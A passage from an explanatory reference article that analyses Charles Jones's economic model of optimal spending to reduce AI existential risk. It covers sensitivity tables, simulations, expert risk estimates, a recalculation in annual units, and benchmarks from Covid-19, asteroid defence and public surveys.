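| Risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% | 80% |
| One fifth of the risk is removable (φ = 0.2) | 5.9% | 0.93% | 33% |
| Four fifths are removable (φ = 0.8) | 20.8% | 0.39% | 76% |
| Less effective spending (ξ = 0.2) | 7.2% | 0.93% | 15% |
| More effective spending (ξ = 0.8) | 12.5% | 0.57% | 87% |
| VSL of $5 million | 8.3% | 0.78% | 44% |
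| VSL of $15 million | 20.2% | 0.62% | 75% |
| Danger arrives in 5 years | 16.9% | 0.78% | 44% |
| Danger arrives in 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% | 76% |
| One future generation counts | 29.5% | 0.56% | 87% |

The three-factor formula helps to explain the first row. At the best budget, the elasticity is 0.275, far above the 0.01 of the rough estimate. The remaining risk is 0.67%, and the value of life is about 103 years of consumption, because people who spend 15.8% of their income on safety have less left and value each dollar more. The product of the three factors is 0.19, which matches the ratio of safety spending to remaining income (15.8/84.2). These are the published figures. The formula for WTP was divided by T and this one is not, so the next section checks whether the costs and benefits cover the same years.

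We solved the model as published and reproduced the shares in the table. We also used it to calculate the variations below that have no named source.

The 29.5% budget in the last row differs slightly from its description. Jones says that adding one future generation is equivalent to tripling the value of life, but exact tripling gives a budget of 27.4%. The budget is 29.5% if present people lose 30 years each and future people, not yet born when the danger arrives, lose a full lifetime of 80 years. That seems a sensible way to count, and it multiplies the value at stake by about 3.7.

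The best budget rises with ξ at first and then falls. When spending is ineffective, little of it is worthwhile, and when it is very effective, a modest amount removes most of the risk that can be removed. With the other inputs at their baseline values, the best budget peaks at 15.9% of GDP, when ξ is a little below one half. Jones presumably chose his baseline of one half as a neutral midpoint, but it is almost exactly at this peak, so nearly any other value of ξ would lead to a smaller budget.

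The curvature of utility, θ, affects the budget less. Danial Lashkari, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, discussed the study at a National Bureau of Economic Research conference. His slides, *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”* (Lashkari), point out that studies of how the VSL rises with income imply a θ of only 0.3 to 0.8. Using θ = 0.5 with the same VSL raises the baseline budget from 15.8% to about 19%, so this does not weaken the case for spending.

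The final version of the study, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones 2025), is a chapter in a University of Chicago Press book. Its abstract still concludes that spending at least 1% of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios. However, the chapter refers to catastrophic risks "over the next decade or two", while the March version had "over the next decade". In the model, moving the danger from 10 years away to 20 lowers the annual budget from 15.8% to 10.2% of GDP but raises total spending from 1.6 to 2 years' worth of GDP.

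### When the best budget is zero

Society should spend nothing if even the first dollar is worth more as consumption. Jones shows that this happens when, approximately,

ξ × T × WTP < 1

Here WTP is the value of the lives saved by removing all the removable risk, measured in years of GDP. At the baseline it is 0.5 × 1% × 120, or 0.6 years. With ξ = 0.5 and T = 10, the left side is 3, so spending is worthwhile. If φ or ξ were a fifth of its baseline value, or if δ0 were 0.1%, the left side would be below 1 and the best budget would be zero.

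He derives the condition from an approximation that also gives a quick estimate of the budget:

s ≈ WTP − 1/(ξT)

For a risk of 0.5%, the approximation gives 0.3 − 0.2, or 10% of GDP, fairly close to the exact 8.3%. For the baseline it gives 40%, far above the exact 15.8%. It ignores that as spending rises, each additional dollar reduces the risk by less and takes away more well-being. Both effects are large at the baseline budget.

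When the model is solved exactly with the other inputs at their baseline values, the best budget is zero if the risk is below 0.24%, if less than 12% of it is removable, or if spending a year's GDP would eliminate less than 15% of the removable part. Just above these points the budget climbs quickly. A risk of 0.3% already justifies spending 2.7% of GDP, and a ξ of 0.2 justifies 7.2%. Small disagreements about the inputs can therefore change the best budget from nothing to hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

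### Ten million simulations

Because the inputs are so uncertain, Jones also solves the model ten million times. Each time he draws δ0, φ, ξ, T and the VSL at random from the ranges in the first table, with every value in a range equally likely. He repeats this with one future generation included, and again with a risk of up to 10%.

| | Selfish baseline | One future generation counts | Risk of up to 10% |
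| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average of the best budgets | 8.1% of GDP | 18.4% | 20.7% |
| Runs in which the best budget is zero | 33.1% | 15.0% | 12.8% |
| Runs in which it is at least 1% of GDP | 65.1% | 84.2% | 86.5% |

The 65.1% is the basis for Jones's claim that spending at least 1% of GDP is justified in most scenarios. Gilson calculated that 1% of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year. The 65.1% depends on the ranges, which Jones chose without data on what safety spending achieves, so it is not the probability that such a budget is a good idea. Raising the upper limit for the risk from 2% to 10% reduces the share of runs with zero spending from a third to an eighth.

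At the end of his August slides, Jones suggests it is straightforward to justify spending $100 billion, or a third of 1% of GDP. The model hardly ever produces a budget of that size, since only 1.8% of the runs in the selfish baseline have a best budget above zero but below 1% of GDP. The $100 billion is best understood as a cautious first step by someone who thinks the right amount is probably much larger but could be zero.

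A government would also have to choose one budget without knowing the inputs, whereas each run behind the 8.1% average finds the best budget for someone who knows them all. With the ranges of the selfish baseline, the best single budget is about 10.6% of GDP. It is higher than the average because overspending wastes only money, while underspending does great harm in the cases where the risk is large and spending works. So a one-in-three chance that the money is wasted is not a good reason to spend nothing.

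Lashkari suggests guarding further against uncertainty by allowing for ambiguity aversion, which means choosing the policy that does best under the worst plausible assumptions. This justifies a larger budget if only the size of the risk is in doubt. But if the effect of spending is also in doubt, the worst case is a high risk that money can't reduce, and the best budget is then zero.

The simulations also treat the inputs as independent, but they may be related. Many people who think AI is very likely to kill everyone think so because they expect the problem to be hard to solve, so they would pair a high δ0 with a low φ or ξ. Many who consider the danger small expect developers to fix problems as they arise. If high risks tend to come with ineffective spending, spending is worth less than the simulations imply.

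### How much risk reduction money buys

The weakest inputs are φ and ξ, for which Jones has no data. At the end of his July slides, he lists the evidence on the effectiveness of spending among the open questions. A commenter on the forum post *ai safety remains underfunded by more than 3 ooms*, which discusses the study, asked what Jones had assumed about risk reduction per dollar and suspected that reducing the risk is hard.

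In Jones's baseline, the first $100 billion lowers the risk of extinction by about 0.001 percentage points, or 1 in 90,000. Spending $400 billion lowers it by 0.0045 points, less than a twentieth of the reduction that Shulman and Thornley assume for their programme of the same size, which is at least 0.1 points off the risk of catastrophe. However, their programme mainly targets pandemics, and it is clearer what to buy against pandemics than against AI.

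If spending reduced AI risk as effectively as Shulman and Thornley assume for their programme, and half of the risk were still removable, the best budget would fall from 15.8% of GDP to about 2.9%. This smaller budget would eliminate almost all of the removable risk. Compared with Jones's assumptions, optimism about safety research therefore strengthens the case for spending something but weakens the case for spending as much as 15.8%.

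A recent model of a single AI company gives even more optimistic results. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, considers a company that divides its computing power between improving its models, making them safer and serving customers. At first only 5% goes to safety. Moving computing power from customers to safety, mostly early on, lowers the probability of a catastrophe from 75% to 51% in one scenario and from 25% to 14% in another. Customers give up the equivalent of about two months of service. By comparison, reducing the risk by a third in Jones's baseline takes 1.6 years of the whole country's GDP.

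This comparison does not settle what ξ should be. Gan also assumes the effect of safety research instead of measuring it, and describes the results as a conditional scenario built from judgments about risk. Gan also considers a different catastrophe, a permanent loss of human control over AI, which people might survive. The comparison still shows how far apart reasonable-looking assumptions can be. Experience with other threats does not help much either, because the technology is far better defined even for asteroids than for AI, as Chevalier (2025) notes in *Existential AI risk*.

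It isn't clear what would count as safety spending. Lashkari observes that most proposals for reducing AI risk also affect how AI develops. A rule that delays a dangerous AI system costs the government little, but people have to wait longer for any benefits from it. In Jones's model, income grows at the same rate whatever society spends on safety, so the model omits the loss from this delay. Some safety research also makes AI more capable, and Gan notes that it is difficult to tell safety research from capabilities research. A dollar labelled as safety spending could therefore increase the risk, which the function δ(x) rules out.

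Jones also assumes, through the shape of the function, that each dollar is less effective than the one before. That is realistic if researchers start with the most promising ideas. But some measures achieve little until they are nearly complete. An agreement to limit AI development, for example, may do almost nothing until every country that could break it has joined. In such a case a small budget is wasted but a larger one may be worthwhile, so we can't tell from the value of the first dollar whether society should spend anything.

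### How large the risk is

There is more evidence on δ0, though it consists of opinions. The best-known source is a survey that Katja Grace and colleagues conducted in 2023 and published in 2024. They asked 2,778 AI researchers several differently worded questions about the danger. One was how likely future advances in AI are to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of the 1,321 answers to that question was 5%, and the mean was 16.2%. According to *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025), between 37.8% and 51.4% of the researchers gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

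Jones's 1% is lower than the survey's 5%, but the two numbers measure different things. The survey question includes disempowerment, such as humans permanently losing control of their future while staying alive. It also has no time limit, so a researcher who expects a disaster in 2150 would include it. For δ0, Jones needs the probability that everyone dies within about ten years. Someone could accept the 5% and still think 1% is too high.

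The answers also vary widely, with the middle 90% ranging from 0% to 70%, as Kauk (2026) reports in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*. Kauk adds that in another study, the estimates of expert forecasters with a strong general record and those of specialists in the field differed by a factor of about ten. A difference of that size can determine whether any spending is justified, since in the model a 1% risk justifies spending 15.8% of GDP and a 0.1% risk justifies spending nothing.

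Disagreement about the risk affects the budget much less when the estimates are high. A risk of 5% gives a best budget of 33% of GDP, and a risk of 16.2% gives 44%. Tripling the risk adds only a third to the budget, because people who already give up that much of their income are reluctant to give up more. Knowing whether the risk is above or below about a quarter of a percent is more important for the budget than settling the much-debated question of whether it is 5% or 50%.

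Lashkari lists reasons why answers to surveys like this one may be biased, including the wording of the questions and people's tendency to overestimate dangers that come easily to mind. He also quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who objected that many of the questions are written from the perspective of people who already fear extinction. These objections are reasons to doubt the 5% estimate, though they don't provide a better one.

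AI has improved a great deal since 2023, so newer estimates would be valuable, but those available are a poor substitute for another large survey of researchers. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) asked the audience of an event at Harvard a similar question, and the median answer before the event was around 50%. The study attributes the large difference between this and the researchers' 5% partly to the audience having chosen to attend. People who spend an evening on AI risk are likely to be more worried about it than most.

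In November 2026 Kauk asked 241 language models the 2023 question. Their median answer was 10%, and the middle 90% of the models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%, a far narrower range than the researchers gave. More expensive models gave somewhat higher answers. The models have learned from what people have written, including earlier surveys, and Kauk considers it unlikely that their answers are independent judgments, so their agreement should not be treated as evidence that the risk is 10%.

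Evan Hubinger's 10% estimate from September 2026 covers the ten years in Jones's baseline, but it is the view of one person, who knows the technology well and works among people who worry about it. In the published model, a 10% risk leads to a budget of about 40% of GDP if half of the risk can be removed and spending a year's GDP would remove half of that removable part.

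## Checking that costs and benefits cover the same years

The best budget for reducing a risk can't exceed the most people would pay for the reduction it buys, because they would then be better off keeping their money. Jones's published baseline exceeds this limit. Society spends 15.8% of GDP a year for ten years to lower the risk of extinction from 1% to 0.67%, but by the exact formula, people would pay only about 3.9% of consumption a year for that reduction if the danger is ten years away.

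The cause seems to be that the model includes ten years of spending in calculating how far the risk falls, but only one year in calculating what people give up. The calculations below use the March 2025 version of the study and are this reference's own unless a source is named. The January version has the same equations and main results, so the problem was there from the start.

Jones appears not to have issued a correction. The working paper's National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) page lists no revision, and the abstract of the published chapter keeps the original conclusion. Gilson repeated the published figures in January 2026. In slides for a Stanford reunion in May, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026), Jones still described spending a third of 1% of GDP as easy to justify. Chevalier, who wrote a formal comment on the study, found its core message "incontrovertible" and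 did not raise the problem. No one has therefore confirmed or rebutted the recalculation in print, which is a reason to show every step.

### A test in years of consumption

The simplest check is to add up both the cost and the gain over the whole programme, measured in years of present consumption. For example, a society that gives up a tenth of its income each year for ten years to pay for safety spends one year's GDP in total.

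1. The cost is 10 × 10%, or one year of consumption per person.
2. The risk falls from 1% to 0.75%, according to Jones's August 2025 slides. That is a reduction of 0.25 percentage points.
3. After allowing for the ten-year delay, a life is worth 180 × 30/40 × 0.99^10, or about 122 years of consumption.
4. The gain is 0.25% × 122, or about 0.3 years of consumption.

People would be paying $56,000 for something worth about $17,000 to them. (A year of actual US GDP is more than $56,000 per person, which makes the bargain worse.)

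The recommended budget also costs more than the benefit it buys. Spending 15.8% a year for ten years costs 1.58 years of consumption, or about $88,000. This lowers the risk by a third of a percentage point, which is worth 0.41 years of consumption, or about $23,000.

In Jones's formula, the first dollars reduce the risk somewhat more than later ones, but not by enough to make a smaller budget worthwhile. They lower the risk at a rate of 0.35 percentage points per year's worth of GDP, and 0.35% × 122 is about 0.42. The first dollar therefore buys about 42 cents' worth of safety and each later dollar buys less, so no budget is worthwhile at these inputs.

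Shulman and Thornley's estimate passes the same test, since its costs and benefits are both for the whole ten-year programme. The exact WTP formula also passes, because it divides the loss by the number of years in which people pay.

### Where the years get mixed up

In a footnote, Jones sets one year's GDP equal to 1/T, where T is the length of the period in years. If T = 10, an income of 1 is therefore ten years' income, or $560,000 per person at the consumption level he uses. But he gets his value of life, 180, by dividing $10 million by $56,000, which is one year's consumption. Dividing by $560,000 instead gives 18.

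In another footnote, Jones scales down the value of life for the length of the period, but only to allow for the years people will already have lived by then (the 30/40 in the test above). This isn't the missing adjustment, because it doesn't convert single years into ten-year units.

The mismatch is easiest to see in Jones's quick estimate of the best budget, which is WTP minus 1/(ξT). At the baseline, he subtracts 20% from 60% and gets 40% of GDP. But the 60% is a share of one year's GDP, while the 20% is a share of GDP in each of ten years. Spread over ten years, the 60% becomes 6% a year, and subtracting 20% from that gives a negative number. Jones attributed the implausible 40% to the approximations, but the exact equation contains the same mismatch.

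Outside the model, he handles the years correctly. In the abstract he spreads $100,000 per person over two decades, which comes to 5% of GDP a year. In the conclusion he spreads it over one decade and gets more than 10% a year.

His first rough estimate, 1.8% of one year's consumption, is also a total for all ten years. That comes to 0.18% a year, or roughly $56 billion a year if applied to US GDP.

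### The condition in annual units

To correct the model, let income be 1 in each year and let society spend a share s of it in each of T years. People then get the utility of reduced consumption T times, and the quantity to maximise is

T × u(1 − s) + (1 − δ) × βV

Raising s slightly costs T × u′(1 − s), which is T/(1 − s)² when θ = 2. It also lowers the risk, at the rate T × (−ln(1−ξ)) × φδ0 × (1−ξ)^(sT). Multiplying this rate by 122 gives the benefit. At the best budget the cost and the benefit are equal, and T cancels because it multiplies both:

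1/(1 − s)² = −ln(1−ξ) × φδ0 × 122 × (1−ξ)^(sT)

Jones's equation is the same except that the right side is ten times as large, because he includes T in the benefit but not in the cost.

When s is zero, the left side is 1 and the last factor on the right is also 1. Spending is therefore worthwhile only if

−ln(1−ξ) × φδ0 × 122 > 1

With ξ and φ at one half and a risk of 1%, the left side is 0.693 × 0.5 × 0.01 × 122 = 0.42, the same 42 cents as before. For it to reach 1, the risk must be at least 1/(0.693 × 0.5 × 122), or about 2.4%. In the published model the corresponding threshold is 0.24%. (Discounting the ten annual payments by 1% a year, as a stricter calculation would, lowers the 2.4% only to 2.3%.)

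For risks above the threshold, we have to solve the equation by trial. At a risk of 5%, setting s = 8.3% makes the left side 1/0.917², or 1.19. The right side is 0.693 × 0.025 × 122 × 0.5^0.83, which is also 1.19, so the best budget is 8.3%.

| Risk if nothing is spent | Best budget as published or by the published equation | Best budget in annual units | In annual units, with remaining life worth three times as much |
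| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 15.8% | 0 | 2.7% |
| 2% | 23.2% | 0 | 10.3% |
| 3% | 27.4% | 2.7% | 14.7% |
| 5% | 33% | 8.3% | 20.2% |
| 10% | 40% | 15.8% | 27.4% |

Each budget is a share of GDP spent every year for ten years. With a ten-year period, each published budget is correct for a risk ten times as large as the one Jones attached to it, which is why the 15.8% budget he gives for a 1% risk appears again at a 10% risk.

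The last column shows the budget if one future generation counts and, as Jones describes this case, the value of life triples. At a 1% risk, the budget is about 2.7% of GDP. It rises to 4.9% if each future person counts for a full 80 years, the assumption that reproduces his published 29.5%.

Jones also ran ten other selfish cases, each changing one input from the baseline, and the best budget was originally above 5% of GDP in all of them. In annual units, the best budget is zero in all ten. Spending comes closest to being worthwhile in the case where a year's GDP would remove 80% of the removable risk. In that case, the first dollar buys 98 cents' worth of safety.

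No rerun of the ten million simulations in annual units is available, so there are no corrected figures for the 8.1% average or the 65.1% of runs with a budget of at least 1% of GDP. The error makes safety spending look 5 to 20 times as worthwhile as it should, depending on the length of the period, so the true share of runs with no spending must be higher than the published 33.1%. The same error affects budgets calculated from the published equation in the previous section, such as the best single budget of 10.6%.

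With a threshold of 0.24%, most people who take the danger seriously would have supported a large budget. A threshold of 2.4% lies between Jones's own 1% and the 5% median from the survey of AI researchers, so support for a large budget now depends on which estimate someone accepts.

### The discussion at the NBER Summer Institute

Danial Lashkari's discussion slides are from the NBER Summer Institute in July 2025. The title slide is dated July 18, 2023, which must be a mistake, since Jones had not yet written the paper. Lashkari called the study "admirably bold", praised its simple and transparent analysis, and urged economists not to abandon important problems for lack of data. His slides include a version of Jones's condition that makes the mismatch in years easy to find, although he does not mention the mismatch in them.

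In that version, society should keep spending as long as one more dollar per person lowers the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 10 million, which is what a VSL of $10 million means. Because everything is in dollars, the length of the period can't cause confusion. Lashkari puts GDP per person at $86,000. In Jones's baseline, the first dollars lower the risk by 0.35 percentage points per $86,000, or about 1 in 25 million per dollar, so even the first dollar falls well short of the required 1 in 10 million.

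Lashkari's slides show two estimates of the best budget instead of making this comparison. The "intuitive approach" multiplies $100,000 by an elasticity of 0.01, which Lashkari marks with question marks, and gives $1,000 per person. The calibrated model gives 0.16 × $86,000, or about $14,000. The gap is larger than it looks, because the $1,000 is a total and the $14,000 is due every year for ten years. Much of the gap comes from the model's higher elasticity, but the mismatch in years also contributes.

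Most of Lashkari's questions concern what the model leaves out. One is whether an existential catastrophe has to end in death. The slides mention mass unemployment, the concentration of economic and political power, and the loss of fulfilment through work. If safety spending also prevented some of these, its benefits would exceed the value of the lives saved. These other benefits would have to be worth about 1.4 times as much as the lives to raise the return on the first dollar from 42 cents to a dollar. That is conceivable, but it would need a separate argument, because the VSL doesn't measure those losses.

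Lashkari also doubts the comparison with Covid-19, where the deaths and the costs of preventing them were both well defined. Climate change may be a closer parallel, though its dangers are more predictable and concrete than AI's. According to the slides, the US was spending about 0.6–1.2% of GDP on reducing climate change and investing about 1% in AI. Jones's 15.8% would be about sixteen times that investment in AI.

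In Jones's model, society chooses one budget at the start and keeps to it, but in reality people will learn more about the danger as AI develops. Suppose there is a one-in-five chance that the risk is 5%, and otherwise there is none. The average risk is then 1%, and with Jones's other inputs and no further information, the best budget is zero. If society instead learned at the start that the risk was 5%, it would spend 8.3% of GDP a year to reduce it. Research that measures the risk can therefore be worth funding even when a large programme to reduce it is not.

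### Can the published budgets be defended?

Jones may have meant a single payment, since his slides call x a "one-time investment". Counting the cost for one year would then be right, but the reduction in risk must also be what one year's spending achieves. Spending 15.8% of a single year's GDP lowers the risk only from 1% to 0.95%, which is worth 0.06 years of consumption and costs 0.16 years.

The published equation would be correct for a single payment if spending a tenth of a year's GDP halved the removable risk. Spending a whole year's GDP would then remove 99.9% of it, which contradicts the fall in risk from 1% to 0.75% in Jones's slides. If spending were that effective and spread over ten years, the best budget at a 1% risk would be about 2% of GDP a year. This reading could support the claim about 1% of GDP, but not the 15.8% figure.

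The published figures would also be right if the VSL were $100 million, ten times the usual value, but nobody defends that as an estimate of what people pay for their own safety. People who care about future generations could still reach the same total. If each future life counts as much as Jones assumes, including between three and four future people for every person alive today makes 15.8% the best budget at a 1% risk, and many longtermists would include far more. But a defence that relies on future people can't support Jones's most striking claim, that large budgets are justified even for people who are entirely selfish.

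Jones suggests that AI may make income grow rapidly, which would make payments easier to bear. Suppose consumption doubled before the first payment and the same share of GDP still bought the same reduction in risk. With the baseline utility function and a 1% risk, the first dollar would buy 94 cents' worth of safety. Doubling consumption would therefore strengthen the case for spending a good deal, but not quite enough to justify any.

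A more straightforward defence is to assume a higher risk. Someone who agrees with Evan Hubinger that there is a 10% chance of extinction within ten years, and who accepts Jones's other inputs, should favour spending 15.8% of GDP a year. At the survey's 5%, the budget is 8.3%, although the survey's question was broader. But Jones's argument to Gilson that a 1% probability is already enough to justify economically large actions no longer holds. People would still pay a lot to eliminate a 1% risk, but if safety spending is as ineffective as he assumes, it wouldn't reduce the risk enough to be worthwhile.

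The assumption about effectiveness is also the easiest to reject, since the first measures society takes could be much cheaper than his formula implies. If the risk is 1% and half of it can be removed, some spending is worthwhile if spending a year's GDP would eliminate more than 81% of the removable half. If money worked as well against AI risk as Shulman and Thornley assume for their programme, the best budget would be about 1.4% of GDP a year, compared with 2.9% under the published equation. However effective the spending is, the best budget for this risk never rises much above 2%, because very effective spending soon leaves little risk to remove.

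Jones's smaller proposal of $100 billion comes to about $294 for each of 340 million Americans. A life lost in ten years' time is worth 122 × $56,000, or $6.8 million, so the money is well spent if it lowers the risk of extinction by at least 1 in 23,000. In Jones's baseline it lowers the risk by only 1 in 90,000, which is too little to justify the spending, but at Shulman and Thornley's rate it would lower the risk by 1 in 4,000, which is easily enough.

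## Comparing the estimates with what societies actually pay

Societies' spending on large dangers provides a separate check on these calculations. If a country spends $1 billion and prevents 1,000 deaths on average, it evidently values a life at $1 million or more. We can infer that it values a life at no more than that only if it refuses to spend more at the same price per death prevented. Both inferences require that the country chose the amount and knew roughly how many deaths the spending would prevent.

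### Covid-19

Jones uses the Covid-19 pandemic as a benchmark. The United States lost nearly 4% of a year's GDP, and about 0.3% of the population died. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least as large, so Jones suggests that spending a similar share of GDP to reduce it could be worthwhile.

At $85,000 per person, 4% of GDP is $3,400. The value of a life implied by giving up that much for Covid-19 precautions depends on how many more people would have died without them. If the precautions saved another 0.1% of the population, the implied value is $3.4 million, and if they saved 0.5%, it is $680,000 (the calculations in this section are this reference's own unless a source is named). Dividing by the 0.3% who died would give $1.1 million, but those people died despite the precautions, so 0.3% isn't the reduction in risk that the $3,400 bought. The baseline VSL falls to about $3.6 million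 for people who lose 14.5 years of life, as the average Covid victim did, instead of 40. The implied value is therefore either close to this adjusted baseline or far below it, depending on how many lives the precautions saved, which nobody observed.

Much of the loss was also involuntary. A waiter who lost a job because customers stayed at home did not choose to give up a year's wages for safety. Jones's study attributes the loss to individuals who limited their activity, but in the interview with Gilson he attributed it to lockdowns and other public health measures. The loss would be evidence of people's own decisions under the first explanation and of officials' decisions under the second.

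Jones concedes that the pandemic was short and that there is little reason to think 4% was the optimal amount. The figure is far below the 28% of a year's consumption in his own pandemic study. The short duration also matters when applying the benchmark to AI, because 4% of one year's GDP spread over ten years is only 0.4% a year. Scaling that up from a 0.3% risk to a 1% risk gives 1.3% a year, and only if the money removes the whole risk. The pandemic shows that a rich country can bear a loss of 4% of GDP for a year, but it doesn't show how much people value their safety.

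### Who would pay

Chevalier points out in her comment on the study that Jones does not say who would do the spending. She suggests that the natural extension of his model is for each national government to spend on behalf of its citizens, in proportion to GDP. At 1% of GDP, the United States would pay about $310 billion a year and the whole world about $1.2 trillion.

Each country gets much more for its spending if the others also spend. At Jones's assumed effectiveness, $100 billion of American spending returns only about 26 cents per dollar to Americans, because it lowers the risk by 1 in 90,000 instead of the 1 in 23,000 needed to break even. But the spending also protects foreigners. If the VSL is proportional to income, the lives of everyone in the world are worth 3.9 times as much as American lives alone, so the worldwide return is about one dollar per dollar spent. If every country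 spent the same share of its GDP as the United States, the total would be $387 billion, the risk would fall by about 1 in 23,000, and Americans would break even.

This result assumes that the "year's GDP" in Jones's calibration is US GDP. If it is world GDP, his figures already include everyone's payments, and each dollar spent returns only 26 cents even with full cooperation.

Smaller countries have much less reason to act alone. On the same assumptions, a country with 1% of world income gets back about one cent for each dollar it spends, so it does better to let others pay, which is known as the free-rider problem. When South Carolina Public Radio (2015) asked the economist Alex Tabarrok why everybody can't simply chip in a dollar for asteroid defence, he answered that each person would notice the others paying and spend the dollar on a chocolate bar instead. A national government can solve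 this problem among its own citizens by taxing them, but no government can tax the whole planet.

Chevalier argues that Covid-19 and ordinary safety rules are poor guides to what a country would spend to prevent extinction. People who stayed at home during the pandemic reduced their own risk more than anyone else's, and governments that paid for vaccines could give them to their own citizens first. Preventing extinction would benefit every country, so what a country has spent to save its own citizens may not predict what it would spend to save everyone.

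For AI, she sees a danger beyond free riding. If the United States restricts AI development, poorer countries, which gain more from extra income, may take more risks to get the economic benefits, and this would undo part of the reduction in risk. Jones describes a similar problem among AI companies as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party's best choice leaves all of them worse off. Each company reasons that the others will race whether or not it slows down, and that it may be safer than they are. One of his suggestions is to tax GPUs, the chips that run AI, and spend the money on safety research.

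### What asteroid spending implies

Chevalier compares AI to asteroids because a large one could end civilisation, and a country that deflects it protects everyone else as well. In 2005 Congress told NASA to find at least 90% of nearby objects 140 metres or larger by 2020, but at first it provided little money. Serious work on deflection began in 2015, when NASA created its Planetary Defense Coordination Office and received funding for the DART mission. In 2022 DART changed the path of an asteroid that was large enough to destroy a city but posed no threat to Earth.

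Her estimate of the value of life behind this spending, which Gans reported from the conference as $750,000, takes four steps:

1. Each year there is a 1 in 700,000 chance of an asteroid that might cause civilisation to collapse, and a 1 in 20,000 chance of one that causes mass casualties locally. The United States covers 2% of the Earth's surface, so she counts 2% of the local strikes. The sum is about 2.4 in a million.
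2. She guesses that the American programme has permanently halved this risk. Over ten years, that is a reduction of 12 in a million.
3. Among 340 million Americans, it prevents about 4,080 deaths on average.
4. She puts the cost, generously, at $3 billion. That is about $735,000 per life.

Her arithmetic is right. The result is a tenth of the $7.5 million she compares it with, which is Jones's $10 million adjusted for the ten-year delay. But some of her steps are doubtful. By adding the two risks together, she treats an asteroid that hits one American city as if it killed every American. The halving is a guess, and although she calls it permanent, she counts only ten years of benefits. The table shows how the result changes under different assumptions.

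| Assumption | Implied value of a life |
| --- | --- |
| Chevalier's calculation | $0.74 million |
| A local strike kills one million people | $1.2 million |
| The programme removed a tenth of the risk, not half | $3.7 million |
| Both of these changes | $6.2 million |
| Benefits last 40 years, at no further cost | $0.18 million |
| A local strike kills one million, and all eight billion people count | $0.05 million |

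The $6.2 million is close to her benchmark, so the claim that the United States undervalues lives tenfold depends largely on the guess that the programme halved the risk. The last row supports her broader point that spending is tiny relative to all the lives at stake. Other countries contribute little. Her estimate of European spending, again a generous one, is $193 million a year, or about half as much per person as the United States spends. European incomes and VSL estimates are also about half the American levels, so Europe falls short of its benchmark by a similar factor.

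Chevalier also has to assume constant returns, meaning that the next dollar would have bought as much safety as the average dollar so far. If the programme took the cheapest steps first, the next life saved would cost more than $735,000, and a government could reasonably stop there even if it valued a life at much more than that. She mentions this, and adds that DART may have worked better than anyone expected when Congress funded it.

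### Do people care less, or do governments underspend?

The low figure has two possible explanations. People may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, so that multiplying the VSL by the population overstates what they would pay. Or they may value their lives as the VSL implies, while governments fail to act on that valuation. Shulman and Thornley favor the second explanation.

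Asteroid budgets alone can't show whether society spends too little, but some details suggest it does. The US government accepts costs of $10 million per life saved when it regulates cars, and a life lost to an asteroid should count the same. The public also supports asteroid defence. Chevalier cites a 2023 Pew Research Center survey in which 60% of adults called it a top priority for NASA and only 9% thought NASA should not do it. She suspects that voters have trouble judging very unlikely dangers and so put little pressure on politicians. The risk from AI is even harder for them to judge, because nobody can tell them its probability.

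Free riding explains the inaction of small countries much better than it explains the American figure. Chevalier's $735,000 counts only American lives, so a government that cared only about Americans and valued each of their lives at $7.5 million would still have had reason to spend more. It would hold back only if it hoped that another country would pay, but the United States and Europe already pay for nearly everything.

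Gans offers another explanation for society's inaction on AI risk. He thinks the only known way to deal with the danger from superintelligent AI is to slow its development dramatically, and that society isn't doing so because AI is too valuable economically. If he is right, the inaction reflects the high price of safety, and we can infer little from it about how much people value their lives.

### What people say in surveys

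In *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026) asked the public almost exactly the question that the models are used to answer. In July 2022, they asked 185 Americans what percentage of global income society should spend on reducing the risk of human extinction from any cause. The median answer was 11% and the mean was 23.1%. The respondents' median guess of how much the world already spends was 2%.

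The 11% is higher than the baseline model would predict. The median respondent put the chance of extinction in the next 100 years at 5%. If that risk is the same every year, the model predicts that an average American with 40 years left to live would pay about 4.3% of consumption a year to remove it completely. So these answers don't suggest that people care less about extinction than the VSL implies.

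But it is easy to support spending 11% of global income when you don't have to pay for it. The respondents did not learn what the money would achieve or what they would have to give up. Their answers may also depend on the belief that the world already spends 2%. Someone who meant "five or six times as much as now" would support a much smaller sum after learning that current spending is far below 2%.

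Support for preventing extinction was lower when Coleman and colleagues made people choose between goals. In the 2022 survey, 62.7% agreed that it should be the very highest priority of governments and society. In March 2024, another 251 Americans ranked it among eight issues, and on average it came sixth, behind healthcare, poverty, education, homelessness, and law and order, and ahead of transportation and car crashes. The Americans in the 2022 survey gave a median of 30% for how likely extinction would have to be this century for preventing it to deserve first place. A sample of 143 people in China gave a median of 40%, though their median estimate of the actual risk was 15%.

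Two experiments suggest that calculation has little influence on these priorities. In one, with 1,000 Americans, half of the participants first considered a risk to a city of one million people. This lowered their median threshold for making extinction the top priority from 20% to 9.5%, but did not increase the weight they gave it against other issues. In the other, with 568 people, some received 10 to 15 minutes of training in multiplying the probability of a harm by its size. The training did not change their priorities either.

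*The Psychology of Existential Risk* (Schubert, Caviola and Faber 2019) found that people don't see extinction as uniquely bad compared with a catastrophe that kills nearly everyone, partly because they focus on the immediate victims. This may help explain low spending. It is relevant to the much larger estimates that count future generations, but it isn't a reason to reduce the selfish estimates, which count only the immediate victims.

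People are much less willing to pay when the cost appears on their own bills. In a poll that EPIC (2025), the University of Chicago's energy policy institute, ran with the polling centre AP-NORC, only 38% of Americans said they would pay $1 a month to combat climate change, down from 52% in 2021. About two in ten would pay $75 or $100 a month, while 11% of average consumption is more than $500 a month. Climate change isn't extinction, and many people may have refused because they dislike the policy or doubt that it works. Still, most refused to pay $12 a year towards a global problem, which is a good reason to distrust the 11% estimate.

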